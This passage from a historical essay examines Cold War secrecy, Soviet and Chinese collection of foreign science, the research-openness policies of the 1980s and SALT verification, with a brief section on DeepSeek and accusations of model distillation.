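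That fall, Kennedy's officials began to say publicly that the United States was ahead. Khrushchev lost the prestige he had gained by exaggerating his missile force, and the American force was growing. Mihalka considers Khrushchev's deployment of missiles to Cuba in 1962 an attempt to correct the imbalance quickly. The United States discovered them with a U-2 before they were ready, and their removal left the Soviet Union in an obviously inferior position. Iraq before 2003 is a later and more extreme case of a government that suffered because others believed it had weapons it did not have.

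Secrecy was only one cause of the build-up. In a 1968 talking paper, *History of the 'Missile Gap'*, the CIA accepted that its estimates had contributed to the crisis but blamed the impression made by Soviet missile tests and space flights. The agency was defending its own record, but the tests and flights were real. The United States also kept building after September 1961, although it knew by then that the gap did not exist. Soviet secrecy and boasting therefore explain why the build-up won support so quickly better than they explain its final size.

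### Whether concealment bought time

Some concealment made military sense. The first Soviet ICBM sites had little protection against a nuclear explosion, and a handful of bombs could have destroyed them if Washington had known where they were. The September 1961 estimate describes a Soviet decision, in about 1958, to deploy only a few of the cumbersome first missiles and wait for a better model. Secrecy could protect the country until the new missile arrived. Mihalka, who is generally critical of Soviet deception, accepts that deception can serve peace by deterring an attack.

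On this view, the policy worked for about four years but ended too soon. American analysts expected the second type of Soviet ICBM to be ready in the latter half of 1962, about a year after they discovered how few of the first type there were. The Cuban missile crisis came in October 1962, while Moscow was still weak.

Hiding its missiles' locations probably helped the Soviet Union more than exaggerating their number, which gave the United States a reason to build more of its own. Moscow could have kept the sites secret without boasting about how many missiles it had. But it would still have faced the transparency–security trade-off, because it could hardly have proved how few it had without letting Americans look for them.

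According to the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development*, American forecasts of Soviet strategic forces tended to be too low during the 1960s because analysts did not realize how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed the United States. By Mihalka's count, Moscow had more than 1,400 ICBM launchers by 1970. Although secrecy sometimes made the Soviet Union look stronger than it was, it may have helped Moscow in this period, since the Soviets caught up while Americans were underestimating their plans.

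Mihalka sees a consistent Soviet policy of pretending to be strong when weak and merely equal when strong, but he acknowledges that little direct evidence ties Soviet deployments to a deception program. Although the Soviets were constantly secretive, their deception may have been largely improvised. They apparently built no dummy ICBMs to support Khrushchev's claims, and they left the missile sites in Cuba uncamouflaged until after the American blockade began.

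### What secrecy cost the Soviet state

Secrecy also made the Soviet government less efficient. In *Accounting for Secrets*, Mark Harrison (2013) measured part of this inefficiency using the records of the KGB in Soviet Lithuania, which had about 1,200 employees in 1971. He found that officials recorded every movement of a classified document, from its creation to its destruction or transfer to an archive. These records were also secret, so officials had to track them too.

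The procedure multiplied paperwork. If officials create 34 tracking records for every 100 secret documents and must track those records in the same way, they need about 12 more records for the first 34, about 4 more for those 12, and so on. With *r* tracking records per document, the total is 1/(1 − *r*) times the original number, so 100 secret documents lead to a total of about 152 documents and records.

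Harrison sorted the catalog descriptions of 1,003 management files opened between 1954 and 1982 and found that 34 percent concerned accounting for secrets, compared with 20 percent for police work, the next largest category. In 1973 alone, 1.3 million secret and top secret items passed through the agency's offices, about 1,000 per employee. For comparison, he estimated that in 2010 three American departments responsible for most classification spent the equivalent of 3.1 percent of their relevant personnel costs on protecting classified information.

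The two percentages are not strictly comparable, because one is based on surviving files and the other on dollars, decades later. The KGB, which enforced secrecy throughout the Soviet state, may also have been more careful than other agencies. Harrison does not apply the one-third figure to the whole government, although he thinks it may be too low for the KGB, which probably destroyed many of its ledgers. Even a large error would leave the Soviet burden well above the American one.

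Harrison (2017), in *Secrecy and State Capacity*, describes how secrecy also caused delays. In June 1947 Stalin introduced severe penalties for carelessly disclosing state secrets. The location of every labor camp was secret, so a camp commandant could no longer legally tell a supplier where to send food or give the state bank the details it needed to make a payment. Frightened commandants wrote to their superiors, who consulted repeatedly without adopting any solution. The camps kept running because officials found ways around the law. The government's instructions for handling secret papers were top secret, so officials cleared only for "secret" papers could not read the rules they had to follow.

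Secrecy also limited whom the state could employ in responsible jobs. In Lithuania, the KGB refused about 7 percent of applications for security clearance in both 1973 and 1981. In one city it held 128 pieces of compromising information on 79 people in senior posts. Only three of these pieces concerned the person's own recent behavior. Most of the rest concerned family background and events during or just after the war, which were poor guides to present loyalty or ability.

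Even Soviet leaders did not know how much they spent on defense. A military source in the 1980s said that four people had access to the true figure, but Harrison concludes that nobody did. Hidden subsidies had made weapons look so cheap that officials could not work out their real cost. For 1980 the government published a figure of 17.1 billion rubles, while the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated 48.7 billion and the CIA 94 billion. When Mikhail Gorbachev wanted to publish a truthful figure to win Western trust in arms talks, his officials took until May 1989 to give him one. It was 77.3 billion rubles, almost four times the budget previously published for that year but below even the most moderate Western estimates. The government also kept its own arms negotiators ignorant of its weapons.

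Harrison argues that Soviet rulers' willingness to accept such heavy burdens shows how much they valued secrecy as a way to stay in power, and he does not call their choice irrational.

### Noise from an open society

Open societies can mislead their rivals too. In 1999 the political scientists Bernard Finel and Kristin Lord argued that an open country sends out so many contradictory signals that a rival may pick the wrong ones. They studied seven crises, from the War of 1812 to the Sino-Soviet border dispute of 1969, according to the Wilson Quarterly's *Too Much Information*. Neither side wanted war in any of them, but four ended in war. They found that openness often made matters worse, though its effect in the First World War was unclear. In one case, a lack of openness appeared to help ease tensions.

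Their 1967 example is the war between Israel and Egypt. The Egyptian president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, could read the Israeli press, which emphasized Israeli leaders' most belligerent statements and also reported that Israelis disagreed about how to respond to him. He could find support there for whatever he already believed. He concluded that he could safely prolong the crisis for political gain, but it ended in a war that neither side had wanted.

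In 1898 Britain and France, both with a free press, nearly fought over territory in the Upper Nile Valley. Newspapers in each country played up threats and played down conciliatory remarks. The leaders kept talking in secret, and France eventually backed down. Finel and Lord suggest that without so much openness the crisis might have ended sooner or never begun. Katagiri and Min support part of this explanation in *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals*, where they argue that private messages let governments communicate more precisely than public statements do.

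Seven crises cannot show whether openness makes war more likely overall, because any disputes that openness settled early never became crises and are missing from the sample. In *What you don't know can hurt you*, Bell (2013) made a broader comparison of how much access countries gave foreign media between 1982 and 1999, and found that countries that gave more access were less likely to start conflicts. This does not refute Finel and Lord, because an open country may start fewer conflicts and still be easy to misread. Countries that admit foreign reporters may also be more peaceful for other reasons.

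A closed press would not remove all the noise, either. Casler and Jost (2025), in *Lost in Transmission*, argue that a government's own bureaucracy can garble its messages, citing India's negotiations with China in 1962 and Pakistan in 1965. Yoder and Spaniel (2022), in *Costly Concealment*, base a case for openness on the kind of burden that Harrison measured. In their formal model, a government that secretly plans aggression must restrict communication among its own officials, which makes its policies worse. If such plans are hard to hide, seeing no sign of them gives a rival some reassurance. The argument is weaker when there are many hostile statements to read, as there were in Israel in 1967.

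Finel and Lord's examples concern what a rival intends to do, which is harder to learn from public sources than what weapons it has. Moscow could get a fair idea from American budgets and hearings of how many missiles the United States was building, but could not tell from them whether it planned to use them first. In *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, Burr and Savranskaya (2009) describe interviews about the years 1965 to 1985 with former Soviet defense officials, nearly all of whom had believed that the United States was preparing to strike first. One reason was that satellite photographs showed American missile silos close together and poorly protected, which suggested that the missiles were meant to be fired before an attack could reach them. The fear had some basis, since American war plans included an option to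 strike first if a Soviet attack seemed imminent. For a treaty limiting missile numbers, a rival mainly needs an accurate count, which American openness made easier to get.

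## How the Soviet Union and China collected foreign science and technology

Openness made American forces easier to count, and it also helped Soviet engineers build their own weapons. Journals, patents, conference papers and government databases explained the workings of much of the new American equipment. Engineers could use this material only after someone had found it, translated it and passed it to them. The Soviet Union and China both built large state organizations to do this, and both also bought or stole what they could not get from open sources.

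### Fission papers and the Smyth report

In early 1942 Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist serving in the air force, visited a university library in Voronezh to see how foreign colleagues had responded to a discovery he and Konstantin Petrzhak had made in 1940, that uranium nuclei sometimes split on their own. He found no response, and the leading American nuclear physicists seemed to have stopped publishing on fission. Since 1940 a committee under the physicist Gregory Breit had been persuading American scientists and editors to hold back papers with military uses. Flerov concluded that the United States was working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet program.

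His inference depended on American physicists normally publishing their work. Suppose that scientists in an open country publish nothing on a promising subject 90 percent of the time if their government has a secret project, and 5 percent of the time if it has none. Silence then multiplies the odds of a secret project by 18. In a closed country, where scientists might publish nothing 80 percent of the time even without a project, the same silence multiplies the odds by only about 1.1.

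It is unclear how much effect Flerov's letter had. Soviet spies in Britain had reported on British bomb research the previous fall, and Moscow did not approve a small uranium project until September 1942.

The United States published the Smyth report, its official history of the atomic bomb project, on August 12, 1945, six days after the bombing of Hiroshima. The report described which methods of producing bomb material had worked but left out the design of the bomb. A Moscow publisher issued a Russian translation within about six months. The first American edition had mentioned a "poisoning" effect that disrupted the Hanford reactors, but American officials cut that sentence from the commercial edition. The American physicist Arnold Kramish noticed that the Russian translation included it, so the translators had evidently compared the two American versions.

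Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who spied for Moscow, had already supplied much more detail about the plutonium bomb than the Smyth Report contained. But any Soviet engineer could read the Smyth Report, while only a few scientists could see what Fuchs had sent. Foreign publications were especially useful in a closed state because they were not subject to the secrecy rules that slowed the use of stolen papers.

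### From a ministry's request to a design bureau

By the 1970s the Soviet Union had a regular procedure for ordering foreign technology. The fullest public description is the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985). The report is unsigned, but in *Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates*, Gates, then the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, hinted at his agency's part in it by telling a recipient that the graphics and style might look familiar.

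The Soviet process began when a design bureau in one of 12 defense industries needed a document, a component or a machine. Its ministry passed the request to the Military-Industrial Commission, known by its Russian initials as the VPK, which included the heads of the main weapons ministries. The VPK combined the requests into lists, set priorities and spending limits, and assigned each item to one or more collectors. These included the KGB, the military intelligence service GRU, their East European partners, the Ministry of Foreign Trade, the Academy of Sciences and the State Committee for Science and Technology. The state committee also processed what arrived and monitored how industry used it. The ministries then reported the time and money they had saved, and the VPK sent the totals to the leaders of the government and the Communist Party.

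In the mid-1970s, the Ministry of the Radio Industry wanted technical documents on three models of IBM's 370 computer, and the VPK gave the job to the KGB. The VPK was also prepared to pay more than 200,000 rubles for selected American research papers on missile defense. By the early 1980s, it was issuing more than 3,500 requests a year, and collectors met about a third of them.

Much of the open literature reached Soviet engineers through the All-Union Institute of Scientific and Technical Information (VINITI), which the Academy of Sciences founded in 1952. VINITI summarized the world's scientific journals in Russian, and by the 1980s it was publishing more than a million abstracts a year. Engineers could learn about foreign work from these abstracts without going through the intelligence services. CIA's *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Its National Security Implications* (1982)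 says that the State Committee for Science and Technology tried open and legal means first and turned to the intelligence services when those failed.

The two kinds of collection often overlapped. Gus Weiss, a White House official who worked on technology policy, recalled a Soviet delegation that obtained visas to visit a watch company on Long Island. Three days before arriving, it asked to add nearly every American computer and semiconductor firm to its tour. The late request was legal and left the Defense Department no time to object. On another visit, to Boeing, a Soviet guest put adhesive on his shoes to pick up metal samples.

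### Open literature and stolen secrets

American officials had only suspected the scale of this effort until 1981, when French intelligence recruited Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB colonel trained as an engineer. Weiss writes in *The Farewell Dossier* that Vetrov photographed 4,000 KGB documents, which became known by his code name, Farewell. The documents contained the names of more than 200 officers of Line X, the KGB's technology collectors abroad, and more than 100 leads on people Line X had recruited.

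Weiss writes that Line X had met two-thirds to three-quarters of its requirements, about twice the yearly success rate in the 1985 figures. Both figures could be right if unmet requests stayed on the list. A request with a one-in-three chance of being met each year has a 70 percent chance of being met within three years.

The Soviet Union acquired roughly 100,000 documents a year through the VPK program, and American analysts estimated that about 90 percent were unclassified. Company, export or other controls applied to 10 to 20 percent of these, which left about 72,000 to 81,000 documents a year that anyone could have obtained. NASA documents were the most important unclassified source on aerospace, and the Commerce Department's National Technical Information Service sold reports on weapons such as the F-15 fighter and the Sidewinder missile.

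The most valuable items were much less open. Soviet officials considered only 5 to 10 percent of the fulfilled requests most significant for military research. About 76 percent of the material in this group was probably classified, embargoed or otherwise under Western control, so roughly a quarter was not. The Office of the Secretary of Defense also divided the results by collector:

| Collector | Share of all fulfilled requests | Share of the most significant |
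|---|---|---|
| KGB, GRU and East European services | 60–70% | About 90% |
| Ministry of Foreign Trade | About 15% | About 9% |
| State science committee, Academy of Sciences and foreign economic committee | About 20% | About 5% |

The shares can exceed 100 percent because several agencies sometimes worked on the same request. They also overstate the importance of theft, since intelligence officers collected open material too. The GRU, for instance, supplied papers from an international radar conference that Soviet engineers valued highly. And the VPK figures leave out whatever engineers learned from VINITI's abstracts and ordinary libraries.

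A second program, which did not depend on access to Western libraries, bought production equipment and materials in bulk, both legally and illegally. Before 1980 the Soviet Union could legally import hundreds of tons of the silicon used to make chips. When Western governments restricted these sales, it bought through middlemen. American investigators identified more than 300 firms in over 30 countries that diverted controlled goods, and traced more than 2,500 major pieces of chip-making equipment to Soviet buyers.

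### What the Soviet Union gained

Saving time was probably the largest benefit to the Soviet Union. Soviet officials estimated that documents on the F-18 fighter's radar saved them about five years of development, along with research that would have cost $55 million in the United States. In the early 1980s, Western material helped more than 5,000 Soviet military research projects a year.

From 1976 to 1980, the Soviet program recorded research savings of about 1.4 billion rubles, or 280 million a year, less than the roughly 500 million a year that the Military-Industrial Commission (VPK) set aside for purchases. The program may still have paid for itself, because the VPK may not have spent the full amount and the savings figure excluded capital costs. Soviet managers tended to exaggerate their savings, but American analysts considered these estimates conservative. Designers used only about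 20 percent of the documents and half of the hardware they received.

Copying could keep a country behind, as it did with Soviet computers. In the late 1960s the Soviet government decided to model a new family of computers, called Ryad, on IBM's System/360, partly because so much software already existed for it. Sergei Lebedev, who had designed the BESM-6, the best original Soviet machine, opposed the decision. IBM had announced the 360 in 1964. When the first Ryad machines appeared in the early 1970s, IBM was already selling the 360's successor, the 370, and Soviet engineers began copying that.

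Soviet factories copied Intel's 8080A microprocessor and gave the copy a similar part number. But copying a chip meant tracing every connection, understanding how the parts worked together and mastering the manufacturing process. American analysts expected this to become much harder as chips grew to hundreds of thousands of connections.

They nevertheless believed that the Soviet Union had cut the Western lead in microelectronics, which was 10 to 12 years in the mid-1970s, to between four and six years by 1985. Roald Sagdeev, who had been Mikhail Gorbachev's science adviser, later put the lag in computers and microelectronics at 15 years, according to Weiss. The estimates may differ partly because they measured different things, since a factory full of Western equipment can produce a few advanced chips long before a country can make good computers in quantity. A shrinking lead also helped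 the Americans' case for stricter export controls.

They attributed Soviet dependence on foreign technology to poor incentives, rigid bureaucracy, isolation from the West and excessive secrecy. Secrecy protected a closed state's discoveries from foreigners but also made discoveries less likely. Copying saved money, which CIA's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II* says Moscow could use elsewhere, but it left Soviet designers waiting to see what the West would do next.

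Relying on foreign designs also exposed the Soviet Union to deception. In January 1982 Weiss suggested to William Casey, the head of the CIA, that the United States supply Line X with the products it wanted, altered to fail later. Weiss writes that faulty chips reached Soviet military equipment and that flawed plans disrupted chemical plants. He expected the operation to help the United States even if Moscow discovered it, because Moscow would then distrust everything Line X had collected. Weiss had proposed the operation himself, which is a reason for some caution about his claim that it was a great success.

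### China's system for reading foreign science

China began collecting foreign science soon after the Communists took power in 1949. ITIF's *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025) recounts that a scientists' association in China wrote to Chinese scientists in the United States the following year, asking them to come home. Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology, was one of those who eventually returned. American officials suspected him of being a communist, took away his security clearance in 1950 and kept him in the country for five years before letting him leave. He went on to lead China's missile program, so American suspicion had helped China gain his expertise.

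*China Access To Foreign Technology* (2019), by William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes the system that China developed after 1949 to collect foreign science and technology. Students go abroad, foreign experts visit China, and ministries and overseas societies pass on ideas and recruits. Analysts in China monitor scientific literature around the clock. The aim was to "leap past" basic research and join the advanced countries.

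In a later study for CSET, Hannas and Chang trace the legal basis of China's literature service to 1958 and estimate that it employs about 100,000 collectors, analysts and field workers. The service supported the development of China's nuclear weapons. Chinese uses one word, *qingbao*, for both "information" and "intelligence," and Hannas and Chang suggest that this makes it more natural to treat open publications as serious intelligence. Chinese agencies turn to open publications first, while American agencies tend to use them to support secret reporting.

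*Sources and Techniques of Obtaining National Defense Science and Technology Intelligence* (Huo and Wang, 1991), a graduate textbook by two veterans of China's collection system, explains how the system worked. About 4,000 Chinese organizations did this work. In the chapter *National Defense S&T Intelligence Sources Discussed*, Huo and Wang write that public materials can supply 80 percent or more of the intelligence needed, and that the rest must come from satellites, eavesdropping and agents who buy or steal it. They attribute the 80 percent figure to foreign estimates, so it doesn't measure China's own results.

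The chapter reads like a guide for research librarians. It recommends three annual American defense reports for learning what weapons the Pentagon planned to build and why. It also explains the numbering of "AD reports," the research reports the Pentagon pays for. Of these, 45 percent were open, 39 percent were unclassified but restricted, and 16 percent were classified. By the end of 1985, the United States had released another 113,483 reports that had once been secret or restricted. Huo and Wang also compared suppliers. A Chinese import company took about a year to deliver a congressional publication, while a commercial document service took two or three weeks.

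Huo and Wang were most excited by American mistakes. In the 1970s, reviewers at Los Alamos checked 388,000 documents in 33 days and wrongly declassified about 5 percent, including at least eight with highly secret information on thermonuclear weapons. Although Huo and Wang were experienced collectors and American newspapers had covered the case in detail, they mistakenly believed that Howard Morland had found one of these eight documents in the laboratory's library and used it for his 1979 magazine article on the hydrogen bomb. Another researcher, Dimitri Rotow, found it after the government had gone to court to stop the article.

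The reference list in *Sources and Techniques* includes the 1985 American report on Soviet collection. The Pentagon had approved the report for unlimited release, so its warning about foreign readers became part of a Chinese course on reading American documents. The list also includes a work by A. Mihaylov, apparently Aleksandr Mikhailov, the longtime director of VINITI.

In *A Brief History of the Development of Collection Work*, Huo and Wang complain that offices gathered huge amounts of material for few readers, while people working on the economy could not get what they needed. During the Cultural Revolution, mice ate material that nobody was reading. Departments also duplicated one another's libraries and rarely cooperated.

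An American newspaper later introduced the book to a wider public as a spying manual. Gertz (2000), in *Chinese espionage handbook details ease of swiping secrets*, quotes a passage about judging collection by quantity as if it were the authors' advice, but in *A Summary of Collection Work* the passage appears in a list of outdated habits they wanted to change. Gertz also argues that the book contradicted Beijing's claims to have developed its high-technology weapons independently. Beijing denied that its nuclear program relied on stolen American technology. A textbook on collecting foreign research cannot show how much any particular weapon relied on that research.

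Bookshops in China had sold the manual openly for years, but by 2000 it had disappeared from shops and libraries. Since then, information in China has become harder to get in general. *China's Thickening Information Fog* (2024) describes journalists struggling to get visas, American researchers facing more obstacles to fieldwork, and police investigating or detaining private analysts. The Hoover Institution's *China Refocuses Its Science and Technology Ecosystem* lists "greater secrecy and obfuscation" as a feature of China's current science policy.

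Part of the imbalance comes from how much effort each country puts into reading what its rival publishes. If 60 percent of the evidence of a violation is public, analysts who notice 80 percent of the public evidence would find 48 percent of the total, while analysts who notice 20 percent would find 12 percent. A country can therefore find more of the evidence by hiring more people who know the rival's language and the science. Hannas and Chang recommend a national center for this work in the United States. Hannas has called open-source collection "arguably the most benign aspect" of China's effort, according to CSET's *The US Could Learn Something From China's Spy Tactics*.

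### AI papers, people and model outputs

AI companies have given foreign collectors more material by publishing research papers, computer code and sometimes the trained models themselves. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to reason through problems, along with six smaller models built on existing ones from the American company Meta and the Chinese company Alibaba. Meta and Alibaba had chosen to make their models available, and the reuse was legal. DeepSeek also published its own methods, as Chinese laboratories often do.

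The evidence on how much China relies on foreign expertise is mixed. In 2006 China set up Project 111 to recruit 1,000 foreign experts from the world's leading universities and research institutes, according to ITIF. But in 2025 Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution traced about 200 DeepSeek researchers and found that more than half had never studied or worked outside China. About a quarter had some American experience. DeepSeek benefited from American training, but stricter American visa rules would not have affected most of its researchers.

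Selling access to a model can also help competitors copy it. In distillation, developers train one model on another's answers, so they can reproduce some of its abilities without seeing its code. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. During the peer review of its R1 paper in *Nature*, DeepSeek replied that it had not copied OpenAI's reasoning examples, although the web pages used to train the underlying model might have contained OpenAI's answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Critics pointed out that the American companies had trained their own models on other people's writing without permission.

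These accusations rest largely on the companies' own records, and the companies have a commercial interest in the outcome. Even if the accusations are accurate, the number of exchanges does not show how much the Chinese models improved. Distillation resembles the Ryad program in that a copier must wait for the original, but the wait is far shorter when the original is available online and no factory has to reproduce it.

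Ordinary theft also continues. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centers while working with Chinese firms. The Jamestown Foundation's *The Shapeshifting Evolution of Chinese Technology Acquisition* argues that legal and illegal methods have always been part of Chinese Communist Party strategy, and that the mix has often depended on how willing Western partners were to share.

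### The Corson report and NSDD-189

In the early 1980s, American officials began to grasp the scale of Soviet collection and proposed restricting scientific publication. In August 1982, the Pentagon's objections forced scientists to withdraw more than a hundred unclassified papers from an optics conference in San Diego. A month later, a National Academy of Sciences panel led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, agreed in a published report that the Soviet Union was acquiring a lot of American technology. But the panel, which had received classified briefings, concluded that very little of the damage came from universities or open scientific communication.

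The panel argued that the United States would be safer if it stayed ahead through "security by accomplishment" than if it tried to hide its research. Scientists make faster progress when they can check and build on one another's work, and restrictions would slow Americans as well as Soviets. It accepted classification for some work and proposed limited controls on a gray area of unclassified research, but only if four conditions all applied:

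- The field was moving quickly, with little time between basic research and application.
- The research had identifiable military uses.
- Sharing it would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
- The United States was the only source, or other countries with the knowledge protected it equally well.

President Ronald Reagan adopted the general principle in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189) on September 21, 1985. Under the directive, the results of fundamental research were to remain unrestricted as far as possible, and the government was to use classification when national security required control. The Pentagon had released its report on Soviet collection that month. Its figures partly supported Corson, since the three collectors most closely connected with academic exchanges supplied only about 5 percent of the most significant items. But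 the number of American academic centers on Soviet target lists had risen from about 20 to more than 60. Collectors mostly wanted applied engineering from them, which the protection for fundamental research did not necessarily cover.

Critics now argue that China is better than the Soviet Union was at turning research into products, and that the distinction between fundamental and applied work has become less clear. Strider's *From Innovation to Weaponization* counts more than 100,000 cases of collaboration between American organizations and research institutes affiliated with the Chinese military. Strider sells intelligence on such risks, and its count does not show how many collaborations were harmful. In September 2025 the House committee on competition with China reported about 1,400 papers over two years in which researchers with Pentagon funding had worked with Chinese partners. More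 than half involved institutions connected to China's defense industry. The committee's criticism is stronger because the government was paying for the research and could have attached conditions.

Much AI research meets Corson's first two conditions, since it moves quickly and has military uses. Whether it meets the third varies from paper to paper. The fourth is the hardest to meet, because Chinese laboratories make many of the same discoveries and publish them. The test would therefore support protecting unreleased models and details of how companies train them more readily than restricting ordinary papers.

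The Quincy Institute, a Washington research group that favors military restraint, proposes strict safeguards for sensitive technologies while keeping fundamental research open. It warns that if China becomes the main center of international scientific cooperation, the United States will see less of the frontier research. American scientists who work with Chinese colleagues also learn about their projects, so cutting those ties could make China harder to monitor when it is already publishing less.

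## SALT and the American figures for Soviet forces

Soviet engineers read American publications to learn about American weapons, and Soviet diplomats at the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) depended on the Americans for facts about Soviet weapons too. For most of the decade of talks, both delegations worked with figures for Soviet forces that American intelligence had produced. The talks began in Helsinki in November 1969. SALT I ended in May 1972 with the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited defenses against missiles, and the Interim Agreement, which froze launchers for long-range missiles for five years. SALT II ended in June 1979 with a treaty that set ceilings on launchers and heavy bombers.

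### Soviet diplomats and Soviet secrets

At a reunion of American and Soviet officials in Georgia in May 1994, Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington from 1962 to 1986, said that Moscow had never volunteered a figure for its nuclear arms. It waited for the Americans to offer one and then said yes or no, or sometimes added or subtracted a little. He said that "all the numbers were American" and that the names were too. Savranskaya and Welch (1994) prepared the transcript, *SALT II and the Growth of Mistrust*.

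Backfire was the Western name for a new Soviet bomber that the Americans feared could reach the United States. Dobrynin used the English word in his telegrams to Moscow because he did not know what the plane was called in Russian. The National Security Archive at George Washington University holds the record of a later session in which he recalled that he had never seen a Backfire, only a photograph of one in an American magazine. He once asked Andrei Gromyko, the foreign minister, why the diplomats could not visit a factory or airfield to see the bombers they were discussing. Such a visit was impossible because the planes were top secret.

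The Soviet General Staff discussed how it might fight a nuclear war, but the Foreign Ministry did not. Dobrynin said that he and his colleagues knew only what they had learned from American sources. When he went home, friends in the military and the KGB sometimes explained things to him and asked him not to name them. Moscow even asked him at times to find things out from the Americans. He gradually came to feel that the Americans knew more about Soviet weapons than he did.

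Accounts of SALT I describe the same division. According to Krass's SIPRI book, the Soviet diplomats at the early sessions were poorly informed about the weapons under discussion, and the officers on their delegation were reluctant to help them. The journalist John Newhouse writes in *Cold Dawn* (1973) that General Nikolai Ogarkov took an American delegate aside and asked that the Americans not discuss what they knew of Soviet weapons in front of his civilian colleagues. A Soviet participant, apparently the military expert Yuriy Lebedev, told the Boston broadcaster WGBH in an interview for *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* (1986) that the subject had been "barely familiar to us" at first. He said that learning the American positions had helped the Soviet delegation work out its own.

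Dobrynin was speaking 15 years after the talks and admitted he was exaggerating. He also had a motive to blame the generals for rigid diplomacy that he had conducted himself. Retired Soviet generals at the reunion remembered more planning than the diplomats did, and Dobrynin thought the truth was somewhere between the two accounts. He praised how officers, diplomats and KGB men had worked together in Geneva, and Krass believed that civilians were getting more information by the later 1970s. Dobrynin was also wrong to say "never," because Moscow did hand over official figures near the end of SALT II. But his main point, that a superpower's senior ambassador lacked basic facts about its weapons, fits what the Americans saw in the negotiations.

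### From the 1964 freeze to SALT I

The talks could proceed without Soviet figures because the Americans had their own figures for Soviet forces. Such figures had not been enough in January 1964, when President Lyndon Johnson proposed that the two countries explore a "verified freeze" on the number and characteristics of their strategic missiles, bombers and missile defenses. The idea failed, although it closely resembled what the two governments signed in 1972. Coe and Vaynman compare the two cases to test their explanation of when arms control succeeds.

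The American plan of 1964 called for extensive inspection on Soviet territory. The Soviet government refused, although at one stage it had suggested inspecting declared missiles and the factories that made them. American officials privately did not want inspectors either. They worried that checks on re-entry vehicles, which carry a missile's warheads back through the atmosphere, would reveal how American warheads worked and how they would get past Soviet defenses. They concluded that they could not check Soviet compliance without inspecting Soviet plants, but could not accept inspection of their own.

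In SALT I, satellites took the place of inspectors. The 1964 proposal would have frozen missiles, but SALT I froze silos and submarine launch tubes. A satellite can photograph a silo, which takes months to build and stays in place, but it cannot count missiles in a warehouse.

The choice meant that the Interim Agreement did not limit spare missiles or the number of warheads on each missile. The United States was already putting several warheads on one missile and aiming them at separate targets, a technology known as MIRV. The Soviet Union was about to do the same with much larger missiles. The Department of Defense's *SALT II*, an official history, says that the limits made the arms race worse because both countries could keep adding warheads and improving accuracy.

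Coe and Vaynman credit the success of SALT I to better satellites. They date SALT I to 1979, which stretches the interval since 1964 to 15 years. Corona satellites had been photographing the Soviet Union since 1960, but the coverage and sharpness of the pictures improved after 1964. The comparison with 1964 is suggestive, but the balance of forces had also shifted. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge in a note that a freeze in 1964 would have left Moscow well behind. According to Russian Life (2007), the Soviet Union had about 1,000 ICBMs when SALT I began and about 1,500 when it ended. Satellites therefore better explain why Washington stopped asking for inspectors than why Moscow agreed to a freeze.

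A freeze also suited the Soviet government, which would not state its numbers. The Interim Agreement prohibited both countries from starting construction of fixed ICBM launchers after July 1, 1972, but did not specify how many either had. Only a protocol on submarines contained numbers. The figures usually given for ICBM launchers, 1,618 for the Soviet Union and 1,054 for the United States, are not in the agreement, and the Soviet figure was an American count.

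Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, pressed for numerical limits early in SALT I. In his account, which Krass cites, the Soviet delegation refused to disclose or discuss any numbers until the two sides had agreed on principles. Henry Kissinger, President Richard Nixon's national security adviser, eventually decided that the only way to make progress was to accept a freeze in principle and settle the details afterward.

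Officials in Washington were meanwhile discussing Soviet forces in far more detail than most Soviet diplomats could. Moscow had not yet told even its own ambassador much about its older missiles. Kissinger chaired the Verification Panel, a committee of senior officials from the main departments and the CIA. In the fall of 1972 it considered three possible SALT II ceilings on missile launchers and bombers: about 2,200 (the American level), about 2,500 (its estimate of the Soviet level), and about 1,500. That October a CIA representative told the panel that the agency considered the existence of a big new Soviet missile confirmed, and the panel was planning limits on it.

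### The monitoring rules of 1972

American researchers had worked intensively on ways to check an agreement without entering the other country, according to the Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*. This work led to three rules, which the National Academies reprint as Article V of the Interim Agreement. The ABM Treaty contains the same rules.

Under the opening clause of the SALT verification article, each party "shall use national technical means of verification at its disposal", in keeping with generally recognized principles of international law. The clause does not mention satellites, but both governments understood that it covered them. In the early 1960s Soviet diplomats had argued that photographing a country from space was illegal espionage. The clause made such photography a lawful way to check a treaty. It did not oblige either government to describe its equipment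 or share its pictures. The reference to international law excluded unauthorized flights through another country's airspace, such as U-2 flights.

In the next clause, each party promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means. This barred them from destroying each other's satellites, blinding their cameras or jamming their signals. The promise covered only methods that met the conditions of the first clause, so it did not protect espionage such as stealing documents.

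The remaining clause prohibited "deliberate concealment measures which impede verification by national technical means", but did not require either country to change its current practices for building, assembling, converting or overhauling weapons. Soviet shipyards could therefore go on assembling submarines under a roof, but Moscow could not put new roofs over silos to stop the Americans from counting them. The rule covered only the weapons that the agreement limited. Each government could hide anything else, and neither had to publish any information about itself.

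Suspicions about compliance went to a joint body, the Standing Consultative Commission. The ABM Treaty let each party give the commission whatever information it thought necessary "on a voluntary basis". Robert Buchheim, the American commissioner, explained in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979) that the commission met in private and could publish its proceedings only if both commissioners agreed. Buchheim believed that this made the exchanges more candid, though he accepted that it went against the American preference for openness. Privacy also meant that a closed state could answer an awkward question without admitting anything to its own public.

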